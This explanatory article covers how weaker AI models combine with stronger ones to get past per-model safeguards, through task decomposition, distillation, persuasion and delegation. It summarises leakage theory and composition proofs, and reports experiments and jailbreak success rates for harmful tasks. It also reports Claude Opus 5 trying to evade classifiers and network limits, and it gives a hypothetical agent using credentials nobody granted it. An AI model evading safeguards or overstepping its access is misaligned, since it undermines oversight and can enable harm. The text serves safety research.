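# How AI models get help from stronger models, and what this means for safeguards on single models

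## What it means for one AI model to get help from another

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of examples, that produces text, code or commands in reply to a request. Many models are available, and they differ widely in what they can do. The most capable ones usually run on their developers' machines, and customers reach them through a paid service. Others are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the trained numbers that determine a model's behaviour) so that anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter the model. When two models work on one task, the strong model is the more capable one, usually a leading commercial model with safeguards. The other is the weak model, often an open-weight model with few or no safeguards. The terms are relative, so a strong model of 2024 may well be the weak one in a pair today.

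Developers mostly test and safeguard these models one at a time, but people often use several together. A programmer might have an expensive model plan a software change while a cheap one runs the tests, and the cheap model might send hard questions to the expensive one. A safeguard on a single model can check only that model's share of the work.

### Ability and willingness

A small model on a laptop will probably make many mistakes if asked to translate a long Finnish contract, because it lacks the ability. A large commercial model is able to explain how to kill a frozen process on a computer, but an overcautious one may decline because the wording resembles a question about killing. That model lacks willingness, which here means only what a model will in fact answer, given how its developer has set it up. The word implies nothing about what the model wants.

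Developers make a model unwilling to answer some requests through refusal training, in which they train it further on examples until it refuses requests it judges harmful. They may also add a classifier, a separate program that labels requests or answers as allowed or not and can block an answer the model would have given. Both are per-model safeguards, meaning protections that apply only to one model's own requests and answers.

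The same model can show very different abilities depending on the safeguards around it. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers that watch for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When one is triggered, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. When the classifiers were set to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive cyber tasks, in runs where nobody tried to evade the safeguards. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. The current versions keep this arrangement.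 According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

Developers also measure ability and willingness separately. Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5, one without the usual training to refuse, on harmful influence campaigns. It found that this version was well below the skill needed to run such a campaign by itself. The fully trained version refused the same tasks, so testing it alone would have shown nothing about ability.

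Studies usually measure a safeguard by its attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or in some studies the share of test items, on which the safeguard fails. These two shares can differ widely. If a filter lets through 5% of the requests it should stop, and a tester may try each item ten times, about 40% of the items will get through at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the tries are independent. One of Anthropic's outside partners sent harmful requests about cyberattacks to a single model, Fable 5, in single messages. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known techniques for getting past safeguards, so the attack success rate in that test was zero.

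A single message may not reveal the larger task it belongs to. Suppose a school doesn't want a model to answer its take-home exam, but a pupil pastes each of the twenty questions into a new conversation. Stateless monitoring judges each request alone, so it would find only ordinary algebra problems. Stateful monitoring judges each request together with earlier ones, so it might detect the exam, but it needs records of those earlier requests. Starting with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of all traffic on models of this class, partly to defend against attacks that span many requests.

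### Why strong safeguards go on strong models

Safeguards can get in the way of legitimate work. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5's classifiers sometimes flag harmless requests, and it temporarily diverted most biology and chemistry questions to the older model, even though it saw great promise for the new one in those fields. Putting the same restrictions on weak models would also hinder legitimate work, but would prevent little harm. This is why developers are interested in uplift, the gain in what someone can achieve with a model compared with what they could do without it. A baker who owns a good cookbook gets hardly any uplift from a model that recites a bread recipe, but perhaps a lot from one that can work out from a photograph why a loaf came out dense. For malicious actors, Anthropic defines uplift as help in causing serious harm that they could not have found elsewhere, for instance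 with a search engine. By that measure, a model that provides no more information than a search engine poses little danger, even if it readily complies with harmful requests.

Company policies follow this reasoning. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, named the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity and called for stronger safeguards for that reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 similarly let a model keep the lighter standard of protection if it was far enough below the thresholds, and required the heavier standard for a model past them. Anthropic has issued several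 newer versions since, but still describes its general approach as "proportional".

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) explains why safeguards on single models can seem sufficient. Developers train the most capable models to refuse harmful requests. Less capable open models often have weaker refusal training, and users can undo it by training the model further. In principle, every release is still safe, because only the most capable models can carry out complex malicious tasks, and those models refuse.

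The argument's premise is that no model is both able and willing to do the harmful task, and its conclusion is that the task does not get done with models. The conclusion follows only if ability and willingness stay in separate models, so that the strong model's refusals prevent anyone from using its ability and the weak model has only its own ability to draw on. If useful ability can pass from the strong model to the weak one, or if something can change what the strong model will answer, the conclusion may be false even if the premise is true of every model on the market.

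Fable 5's fallback rests on the same assumption. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests passed to it. Anthropic's own announcement calls Opus 4.8 "a highly capable model in its own right". Both descriptions can be true, but the handover protects people only to the extent that Opus 4.8 is less able than Fable 5 to help with these requests, even when the user can also draw on other models.

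The simplest challenge to the assumption is decomposition, which means splitting a task into parts that different models, or separate requests, can handle. Decomposition isn't harmful in itself. A couple planning a wedding might use one model to work out the seating plan and another to write the place cards, and neither model needs to plan the whole wedding. Jones and colleagues tested decomposition on harmful tasks, giving the strong model only harmless parts. They found that combinations of models succeeded far more often than either model alone.

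### How help passes between models

The most direct way for a weak model to get help is to use a strong model's answers while it works on a task. The weak model itself doesn't change; it just gets extra text as input. Anthropic sells this as a product. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), a cheaper model such as Haiku or Sonnet does the whole job as the "executor", and consults the more capable Opus when it reaches a decision it cannot reasonably solve. Opus only sends back a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the advisor. Sonnet, which is closer to Opus in capability, gained only 2.7 percentage points on a coding test. These results come from different tests, so they aren't directly comparable, but Anthropic's *Advisor tool*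 documentation confirms that the benefit shrinks as the executor's capability approaches the advisor's.

A weaker model can also be trained on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. A small firm might, with permission, collect ten thousand of a strong model's corrections of French essays and train a small model on them. The small model would then correct French better, on a laptop, with no connection to the strong one. Unlike help at run time, this improvement would last even if the strong model's developer closed the firm's account. Anthropic worries that abilities copied this way could end up in models released without appropriate safeguards, so Fable 5 has classifiers for distillation as well.

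Persuasion affects the other half of the assumption, because one model's messages change what another is willing to answer but not what it is able to answer. The overcautious model that would not explain how to kill a frozen process might do so if a second model pointed out that the "process" is a computer program. That refusal was a mistake and dropping it was right, but the same kind of persuasion might also lead a model to drop a refusal that was justified.

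Delegation is when one agent hands all or part of a task to another. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) defines an agent as a model "using tools in loops". A surrounding program, the "harness", calls the model, carries out the action it chose, such as searching a folder or running a test, feeds back the result, and repeats this until the task is done. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts or calls to do part of its work. For example, an agent organising a conference might start one sub-agent to compare hotel prices and another to check train times. Agents can also take on work from other people's agents through marketplaces.

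The last kind is unauthorised use, where an agent uses a model or an account that nobody gave it. For example, an agent tidying a spreadsheet might find a colleague's password for a stronger model in a shared folder and use that model to correct the formulas. This would be a breach even though the spreadsheet is harmless. While monitoring Claude Opus 5 in use inside the company, Anthropic caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, attempts to access a service illegitimately. The service was not necessarily another model.

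These ways of getting help overlap in practice. An agent that delegates a task uses the other agent's answers at run time, and may first have had to persuade it to help. Distinguishing these methods is still useful because a defence against one may do nothing against another. For example, blocking bulk collection of answers hinders distillation but does little to stop someone who needs only one good answer.

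### Who starts it

In a person-directed case, a human decides to bring in the second model, whether they copy text between two windows by hand or write a program to do it. In an agent-initiated case, someone gives an agent a task and the agent turns to another model or agent without being told to.

In ordinary software, a person and a model can share the decision to get help. With the advisor tool, the executor model decides when to call the advisor, but a developer has switched the tool on, chosen the advisor and perhaps capped the number of calls. Executors also aren't especially good at judging when they need help. In Anthropic's tests, a short reminder to consult the advisor raised the pass rate of Haiku 4.5 executors by about 7 percentage points and slightly lowered that of Opus executors. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a person had granted access to the helper for this kind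 of purpose than whether a model made the call. If a person had, the agent is filling in details of that person's plan. Otherwise, the agent has expanded its own access, and the fault lies in its training or permissions, which banning a malicious customer would not fix.

### Delegation mostly runs downward, to save money

Nearly all of this activity is mundane, and its main purpose is to save money. An agent re-reads its entire context at every step, so a job of a hundred steps means paying for a hundred prompts, most of them longer than the one before. Much of the work is routine, such as finding files and running tests. In *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, Mane (2026), an engineer, describes his own set-up, which sends the steps that need judgment to an expensive model and the routine labour to cheap ones.

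Gu and Lin built Delegent, a harness based on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, to measure how much such a division saves. A strong model leads every task, writes short briefs for sub-agents and produces the final answer. The sub-agents run on a small open-weight model on local hardware, and only their reports go back to the strong model, so it has far less to read. Gu and Lin tested this with OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol in the lead and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model for the sub-agents. On 50 long coding tasks, GPT-6.1-Sol's cost fell by 67%, from $2.11 to $0.70 per task, and the pair solved 29 tasks, as many as GPT-6.1-Sol alone. On 694 search questions, its cost fell by 59%, and the pair answered 663 correctly, again as many as GPT-6.1-Sol alone.

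The small model contributed very little ability. Working alone on 30 of the coding tasks, the Qwen model solved five and a 2-billion-parameter model solved none, yet the two did about equally well as sub-agents. The difference came from an instruction telling the strong model to delegate investigation and testing but write the code itself. With this instruction, the team with the smallest model solved 30 tasks instead of 22. Delegation also had drawbacks. The median long coding task took 38 minutes instead of 25, and with Claude Opus 5.5 as the lead model, which plans first and does less routine work to begin with, cost fell only to 69% of the original.

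Delegating to smaller models does not always save money. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jain (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 delegate coding to small models on a laptop. In one study, Opus alone passed 15 of 15 trials, against 12 and 14 of 15 in two set-ups with a small worker. In another, Opus alone passed 45 of 45, against 12 of 45 with delegation. Both times, Opus alone cost less per verified success, even without counting the cost of running the laptop. Part of the failure was due to Jain's rules, which rejected 36 pieces of code only because the worker had renamed some parameters; 19 of them turned out to work. The larger reason is probably that Jain's workers wrote the code, whereas Delegent's mostly looked things up.

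Stronger models also help weaker ones, which is less common than the reverse but legitimate. Mane's rule is to move a review up a tier when a cheaper model can't resolve it, and Anthropic says its advisor tool "inverts a common sub-agent pattern". A strong model's provider therefore can't treat a request as suspicious just because it comes from a weaker model.

How much the helper sees varies a great deal. GPT-6.1-Sol's briefs in Delegent averaged 45 words, and a search sub-agent received only its subtask and the question. Anthropic's advisor receives the executor's full transcript, which is possible because Anthropic runs both models and assembles the transcript itself. When someone runs an open-weight model at home and queries a strong model through an ordinary account, the strong model sees only the text that the person or their agent chooses to send.

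## Theory: why safety checks on single models need not add up

A strong model's safeguards can judge only the text that passes through them. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that better filters cannot remove this limit. It describes a filter as a rule that divides all possible texts into permitted and forbidden ones. The filter passes on permitted texts and replaces forbidden ones with something permitted, such as an apology. Even a filter that never mislabels a text guarantees only that each text is permitted by itself. A person can still collect several permitted texts in separate conversations and assemble a forbidden one from them.

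In their notation, a forbidden text w equals S(e₁, …, eₙ), where the e's are pieces and S is the structure that joins them. Every text can be broken down this way, if necessary into single letters, which any useful model must be able to output. So at some level the pieces are always permitted. The filter has no access to S, which may exist only in the user's head, or to pieces that the user requested in other conversations. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov used this loophole in his fiction, where robots may not harm a human, but several of them can each perform an innocent-looking step of a poisoning.

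The example of letters also shows a weakness in the argument. Letters don't help anyone, because a person who can put them in the right order already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the user must know the structure and which pieces to ask for, and they say the practical risk has to be judged case by case. The risk therefore depends on how much the user learns from the pieces.

### Measuring what leaks

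*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this. It distinguishes a "security adversary", who wants the model to output a particular forbidden text, from an "inferential adversary", who wants to learn something and doesn't care whether any single answer looks harmful. The usual attack success rate measures only the security adversary's success. It would be zero for a model that refused every forbidden request, even if an attacker could learn everything they wanted to know from the model's permitted answers.

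Their measure compares the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a withheld question before and after the conversation. If p₀ is the probability the attacker gave the correct answer beforehand, and p₁ the probability afterwards, the "impermissible information leakage" is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

Suppose a quiz host won't say which of ten envelopes holds the prize, but answers other questions. If a contestant's confidence in the right envelope rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the increase is also ninefold, but the contestant would still almost certainly choose wrongly. The leakage is only about 0.02, because the formula multiplies the logarithm by the final confidence.

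If several answers would count as forbidden knowledge, Glukhov and colleagues add up the leakage for all of them. Confidence the attacker gains in a harmless answer doesn't count. They then average over the replies the model might give. A safeguard meets their standard if this expected leakage stays below a limit, ε, for every attacker in a specified class and every choice of k questions. The measure is easiest to apply to multiple-choice questions. Nobody can write down an attacker's probabilities for every possible version of a long plan or a computer program, so in those cases the measure is more a way to think about the problem than something to calculate.

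Testing every possible series of k questions is impractical. Limiting the leakage of each answer separately and adding up the limits would be much easier, and Glukhov and colleagues prove a theorem about when this works. If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another, given the withheld fact. If ε is 0.1 and the extra term is zero, twenty answers can leak up to 2 on average, about as much as in the contestant's jump from 10% to 90%. A low limit per answer therefore gives little protection unless the provider also limits the number of questions, which it can't do if it can't tell which requests come from the same person.

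The extra term can even account for the whole leak. Suppose the withheld fact is a digit, one answer is a random digit, and another answer is the last digit of the sum of the two. Each answer alone is a random digit and leaks nothing, so ε is zero, but anyone who has both can work out the withheld digit by subtraction. Real answers are rarely related so neatly, and the extra term disappears if the answers are independent given the withheld fact, or if that fact completely determines each of them. Still, the example rules out any general proof that answers which leak nothing separately leak nothing together.

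### What a limit on leakage costs

Glukhov and colleagues also show that limiting leakage makes a model less useful. The simplest safeguard they analyse gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty reply. Leakage falls in proportion to t. If unrestricted answers could leak up to 2 and the limit is 0.1, t has to be 0.05. An empty reply is useless to an honest user, so the model's usefulness also falls to 5% on every question where the provider applies the safeguard. The provider can't apply it only to the harmful questions, because the questions in this kind of attack look harmless.

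Nobody would sell such a product, and better safeguards are possible, but a second theorem restricts every safeguard that meets the limit. An honest user can learn at most ε plus two other quantities. The first is how uncertain someone who knew the answer to the closest harmful question would still be about the answer to the user's question. The second is how much the reply would push an attacker towards permitted conclusions. The theorem hardly restricts what the user can learn if the honest question is unrelated to any harmful one, but the first quantity is zero if the two questions have the same answer. For example, a parent checking homework and a pupil copying it want the same number, and a safeguard that relies only on the text can't give it to one and withhold it from the other. The restriction therefore mainly affects people whose legitimate work is close to something harmful, such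 as the biologists and chemists whose questions Anthropic temporarily diverted from Fable 5.

The theorem sets a ceiling on usefulness but doesn't show how much current safeguards reduce usefulness. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured this loss in a setting with several agents. In their 119 invented scenarios, each agent held one table, such as customer numbers with names or customer numbers with purchases. A questioning agent tried to combine their answers into either a private fact or a harmless one. The researchers gave it a correct plan, so the results approximate the most that could leak, not how often leaks occur.

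With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, agents running on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B blocked 31.1% of attempts to infer something private, and 68.9% of harmless tasks succeeded. When each agent also had to consider what the questioner already knew and might infer, blocking rose to 88.8%, but success on harmless tasks fell to 57.1%. In a third setup, the agents pooled their records of earlier questions and answers, and any agent could veto a reply. They blocked 86.5% of the attempts, and 70.2% of harmless tasks succeeded.

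GPT-5, the stronger model, didn't need the pooling. Once its agents had a list of the sensitive combinations and a record of past questions, they blocked 92.1% instead of 70.5%, and did no worse on harmless tasks. The same information didn't help Qwen3-32B. Much of the shortfall in these tests thus seems to come from agents that lack information about what a questioner has already collected, or can't work it out. That part is avoidable, at least where the agents can share records.

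### Spera's proof

Agents can leak information, but they can also take actions, such as booking flights and running programs. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) offers a model that covers both. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and has a provisional patent on the method. The paper uses "capability" for anything a system can do, such as searching a database or issuing a ticket. A capability hypergraph is a set of capabilities and a list of rules of the form "if all the capabilities in S are present, those in T become available". These rules can express that c requires both a and b, whereas an ordinary graph, whose arrows each run from one point to another, can express only that a leads to c.

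The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is A together with every capability that the rules can eventually produce from it. To compute it, we start with A and repeatedly add the outputs of every rule whose inputs are all present, until nothing new appears. Each round before the last adds at least one capability, so the process must end. Given a set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe if cl(A) contains none of them.

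Spera illustrates this with a system of 12 capabilities for booking a trip to Paris. If an agent starts with only the ability to interpret the customer's request, the rules give it flight search, hotel search and a visa check, but nothing more, because comparing prices also requires the customer's profile. An agent that starts with only the profile gains nothing. Together, the two starting capabilities lead to all 12, including issuing the flight and hotel bookings.

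The proof itself needs just three capabilities, a, b and f, and one rule: a and b together give f. Only f is forbidden.

- Agent 1 holds a. The rule also needs b, so cl({a}) = {a}, and agent 1 is safe.
- Agent 2 holds b. The rule also needs a, so cl({b}) = {b}, and agent 2 is safe.
- The pair holds a and b. The rule applies, so cl({a, b}) = {a, b, f}, and the pair is not safe.

Testing each agent more carefully would not help, because the tests already gave the right result. The same reasoning applies when one model is able but unwilling and the other is willing but unable. Let a be a strong model's answer to a harmless question, and b a weak model's willingness to use that answer for something harmful. Neither model would produce the harmful result f alone, but together they can.

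### How much the proof establishes

The proof is correct and very simple. Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and grants that the phenomenon is old. Logicians know it from Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if p and q, then r". It also appears in Petri nets, a standard model of processes that run side by side, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine separate permissions. Spera claims that the application to AI agents and the methods for checking them are new.

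In *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), Spera translates the model into Datalog, a simple language for database queries, and proves the result again. The proof shows only that safety can fail to compose in a system with joint rules, so Spera's remark that any such system "will exhibit non-compositional safety" is too strong. For example, combining agents does no damage if the joint rules produce only harmless things. And if a alone also led to b, a test of agent 1 would already have found f.

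Two other theorems in Spera's original paper appear to be wrong. In the first, Spera claims that capabilities have diminishing returns, so that adding one never gains more after the set has grown. The three-capability example contradicts this, because a and b each add one capability to the closure on their own but add three together. In the second, Spera claims that it is "coNP-complete" to recognise a minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. That would mean there is almost certainly no fast method. But you can recognise such a set by computing the closure of the whole set, then computing it again with each member left out in turn. Spera's own algorithm does each of these steps quickly, so the theorem can only be true if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof about a, b and f doesn't rely on either theorem.

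A more important limit is that Spera's model treats help as all or nothing. Its rules always work, the list of forbidden capabilities never changes, and no agent loses a capability. A real weak model might receive a good hint and still fail to use it. Spera leaves open how to handle rules that work only some of the time.

### When separate checks would be enough

In this model, testing agents separately is enough to find every danger if each rule has just one input, because anything a pair can reach, one of its members can reach alone. But few complicated tasks are like this, since most steps need more than one input.

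Where joint rules exist, a group is safe exactly when every minimal unsafe set includes at least one capability that nobody in the group can supply. This is the best case for per-model safeguards. A developer doesn't have to make everyone else's models safe if its own model withholds something that every route to f requires and that isn't available anywhere else. In the small example, withholding a is enough as long as agent 1 was the only source of a. But the developer has to know what is available elsewhere, and a new open-weight model could suddenly change that. Checking one known combination is easy, but the number of possible combinations can be enormous, and a provider usually doesn't know what else a customer is using.

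Privacy researchers faced a similar problem much earlier and partly solved it. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes two hospitals that each publish anonymised patient records. An employer knows Alice's age and postcode, and that she visited both hospitals. Her details match four records from one hospital and six from the other, but only one disease appears in both groups, so the employer learns her diagnosis. Each hospital had followed an accepted standard of anonymity. Tests on two census databases confirmed that several such standards fail in this way.

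Differential privacy avoids the problem by adding enough random noise that no single person's data has much effect on the published result. Ganta and colleagues show that this protection holds whatever else an attacker knows, so a hospital can design its release without tracking everyone else's. The solution is harder to apply to AI models. A hospital can hide Alice's record and still publish useful averages, because nobody needs her record in particular. But an honest chemist may need the dangerous fact that an AI provider wants to hide, or something very close to it.

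Another option is to restrict the model to a short list of pre-approved requests and replies, as Glukhov and colleagues (2023) consider. The provider could in principle test every combination in advance, although there might still be too many to test in practice. Such a system would amount to a large lookup table and be far less useful than an ordinary model.

A company that controls all the agents in a system has better options. Engineers often build safe systems from separate parts by checking that each part guarantees what the next part assumes. *Position* (2026) argues that safe deployment of agents requires an architecture of this kind, with three layers. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the modules that developers use to build an agent's tools come with guarantees, so developers don't have to prove everything again for each deployment. The paper warns that a proof covers only a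 mathematical description of a system, which may leave out part of what really happens. For example, an agent's records may show a payment within budget even though the seller charged extra fees.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) lists the conditions its guarantees depend on, including honest signers, a trusted verifier, and a check on every protected action. A firm might be able to meet these conditions for its own agents. They do not stop a person from copying text between two companies' models, because there is no common check between the two models. Chains of agents with different owners need their own rules, such as giving the whole chain only as much trust as its least trusted member.

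### Why the proof gives no frequency

Spera's theorem shows that two agents can each be safe alone but unsafe together. It holds whether one in a billion pairs of safe agents is unsafe or half of them are, so it can't be used to estimate how common unsafe pairs are.

Spera reports that 383 of 900 records of AI agents using tools (42.6%) contained at least one joint dependency, a step that needed two or more earlier results together. The records came from two public benchmarks, and the share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. For ToolBench, an automated rule identified the dependencies, and human labellers checked a tenth of the records. Spera planned to repeat the analysis on two more benchmarks but had no results from them yet.

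These were ordinary tasks, like the trip to Paris, in which needing two things at once is harmless. The figure is evidence that joint rules are common, so we probably can't justify relying on separate tests by assuming that such rules are rare. It doesn't measure how often a joint rule leads to something forbidden. Spera acknowledges that the figures don't show "that any particular production safety incident occurred".

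Two papers describe another of Spera's figures, 38.2%, in incompatible ways. In the original paper, it is the share of cases with joint dependencies and realistic delays in which a simple planning program started a step before all its inputs were ready. The paper presents these as planning errors in benchmark records. *Capability Safety as Datalog* gives it as the share of cases in which two safe sets combined to reach something forbidden, and describes the 900 records as sessions from a telecommunications deployment. The original paper is more credible because it names its datasets and explains how it selected and labelled the records. By its account, the 38.2% doesn't measure harm.

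To estimate how often harm results, researchers would need to know how often the product of a joint rule is dangerous, whether available models will supply all the parts, and how often someone who wants the product succeeds in combining them. Laboratory studies can test whether the parts are available and whether a weak model can use them, but they can't show how many people try. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of systems with several agents, cautions that a weakness found in a benchmark isn't necessarily common in deployed systems.

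## Experiments in which a strong model's harmless answers help a weak model

In spring 2024, Jones and colleagues ran the first systematic laboratory tests of whether a weak model can use a strong model's harmless answers. They presented the work in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Their strong models were the three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from cheapest to most capable) and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. Their weak models included Meta's Llama 2 and two models from the French company Mistral. Much better models have since replaced all of these, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The design is still useful, and later researchers have kept much of it.

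### How the test works

The attacker in this set-up has a set of models, M, and wants to produce something harmful. A success test, r, equals 1 for an output that meets the attacker's goal and 0 for any other output. On each turn, the attacker looks at the transcript so far, τ, which lists every model used, the prompt it received and its output. The attacker then chooses a model m and writes it a new prompt x:

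a(M, τ, r) = (x, m).

The attacker wins if an output passes the test within N turns, and loses otherwise. When M contains only one model, this is the ordinary misuse test that developers run on their own models.

Jones and colleagues point out that the definition is trivial unless something limits the attacker. Someone who can already write the harmful output could ask any model to copy it, and that model would count as misused. They describe two situations in which the attacker is limited. In the first, the attacker wants to automate the work, so a person fixes the strategy in advance and then stays out of it. In the second, the models are so capable that no person could do the task. Their experiments are mostly about automation.

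In each experiment, the strong model received only the hard but harmless parts of the task, and the weak model did the easy but harmful parts. The researchers split two of the tasks by hand. The weak model split the other two itself, so no person had to understand those tasks well enough to split them.

Jones and colleagues compared each pair's success rate with two baselines. In the first, a single model gets the whole task in one prompt. If the weak model already succeeds half the time alone, a pair that succeeds half the time is no improvement. In the second, one model does both the harmless and the harmful parts of the split task, because splitting a task can help even without a second model. Only a gain over both baselines is evidence that the strong model's answers helped.

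### What the pairs achieved

The table gives success rates in per cent. The strong model is DALL-E 3 for the images and Claude 3 Opus for everything else. The strong model's column shows the better of its own results.

| Task | Weak model | Weak model alone, whole task | Weak model alone, split task | Strong model alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
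| Flawed code | Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| Flawed code | Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| Flawed code | Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Explicit images, unusual scenes | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Hacking scripts | Mistral 7B | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| Manipulative tweets, one user | Mistral 7B | 47.3 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
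| Manipulative tweets, two users | Mistral 7B | 17.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 33.7 |

The largest gain in the table came from the flawed-code task, which called for programs that do a given job but contain a deliberate security flaw. Llama 2 70B and Opus together succeeded on 128 of 300 items. Opus alone succeeded on none because it refused every harmful request, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded on at most ten. Llama 2 70B refused 46% of the tasks when it got them whole but only 3% when it did them in parts. Even then it succeeded on just 3.3%, so it mostly lacked the ability, which Opus supplied.

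For the images, the researchers used three sets of 100 captions, all describing adults. The pair reached 30% on unusual scenes, compared with 2% for either baseline. On the other two sets it reached 14% and 54%, compared with 4% and 12% for Stable Diffusion working in two steps. Although the sets were small, these are probably the study's most trustworthy results, because the researchers judged the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which model had made them.

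On the hacking scripts, Mixtral's successes doubled from 14 to 28 out of 130. The weak model divided these tasks itself, so the experiment comes closer to a fully automated attacker, but it still failed nearly four times out of five.

The tweet experiment shows why the second baseline matters. The aim was to make a particular Twitter user think worse of a politician, and GPT-4 simulated the user's reaction. With one user, Mistral 7B and Opus together did 24 percentage points better than Mistral 7B did when it attempted the whole task at once. But Mistral 7B gained 21 of those points by splitting the task itself, without help from Opus. Persuading two users at once is harder, and there Opus added about eight points.

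### Where combining added little

Several pairs barely improved. Llama 2 13B reached only 4% on flawed code because it refused about 84% of the time, even after receiving Opus's harmless work. Mixtral rose from 25.3% to 31.3% with Opus, but with Haiku it scored 24.3%, slightly less than alone. On the 130 hacking scripts, Mistral 7B went from three successes to seven. A weak model can't use good help if it refuses to do the harmful part or doesn't understand the help.

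Jones and colleagues conclude that success rises with the strength of both models, and they expect the risk to grow as models improve. Their data support this only modestly. Opus was the best partner for four of the five weak models on flawed code, but often by very little. Llama 2 70B scored 39.0% with Haiku, 39.3% with Sonnet and 42.7% with Opus, each with a standard error of almost three points. Haiku, the cheapest strong model, therefore provided nearly all of the gain, perhaps because it could already handle programming exercises of this level. The better weak model was also not always the better partner. Mixtral and Mistral 7B did about equally well alone on flawed code, but Mistral 7B did much better with each Claude model.

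The tasks were also artificial. Claude 3 Opus wrote the programming and hacking problems, and GPT-4 judged the results by reading the programs. Hiring experts to check about 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and some of the researchers struggled to judge the code without AI help. They argue that GPT-4's mistakes should affect pairs and single models alike, since the same weak model wrote the final script either way in the hacking task. That's reasonable, but some of Opus's tidy style may still have carried over and led GPT-4 to rate the scripts more favorably. Style probably doesn't explain a jump from 3% to 43%, but it could explain the smaller gains.

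### Questions that weak models get wrong and strong ones refuse

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, criticise the earlier tests for a different reason. They say newer strong models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o don't refuse the example tasks in Jones and colleagues' paper. If so, an attacker could ask a strong model to do those tasks directly, without using a weak model. Other well-known datasets have similar problems. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons, without refusing. Most open-weight models scored above 80% on the relevant parts of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, so they hardly needed a strong model's help.

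To find questions on which help would matter, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 generate several thousand multiple-choice questions. They kept a question only if three capable, less guarded models agreed on the answer, safety-trained Claude models refused it, and two weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% passed, leaving 50 biology questions. The same process produced 15 cybersecurity questions. They named the set Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) and share the questions only under controlled access.

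The filters worked in the sense that scores on BSD closely followed other measures of biological reasoning across ten models (a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions). But the "correct" answers are only those the three models agreed on, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the questions and voted on them. Fifty questions is also a small sample for comparing models.

Brown and colleagues calculate uplift as the attacker's success rate with the strong model's help minus the weak model's success rate alone:

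Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where T is the set of tasks. Their weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, was close to random guessing, which gives 25% with four options. They put the lift from decomposition at nearly 50%, but it varied widely between strong models. In the table, the last column is for a version of the attack in which they had first trained the weak model to divide questions better. All figures are the percentage of biology questions answered correctly.

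| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split, with the weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |

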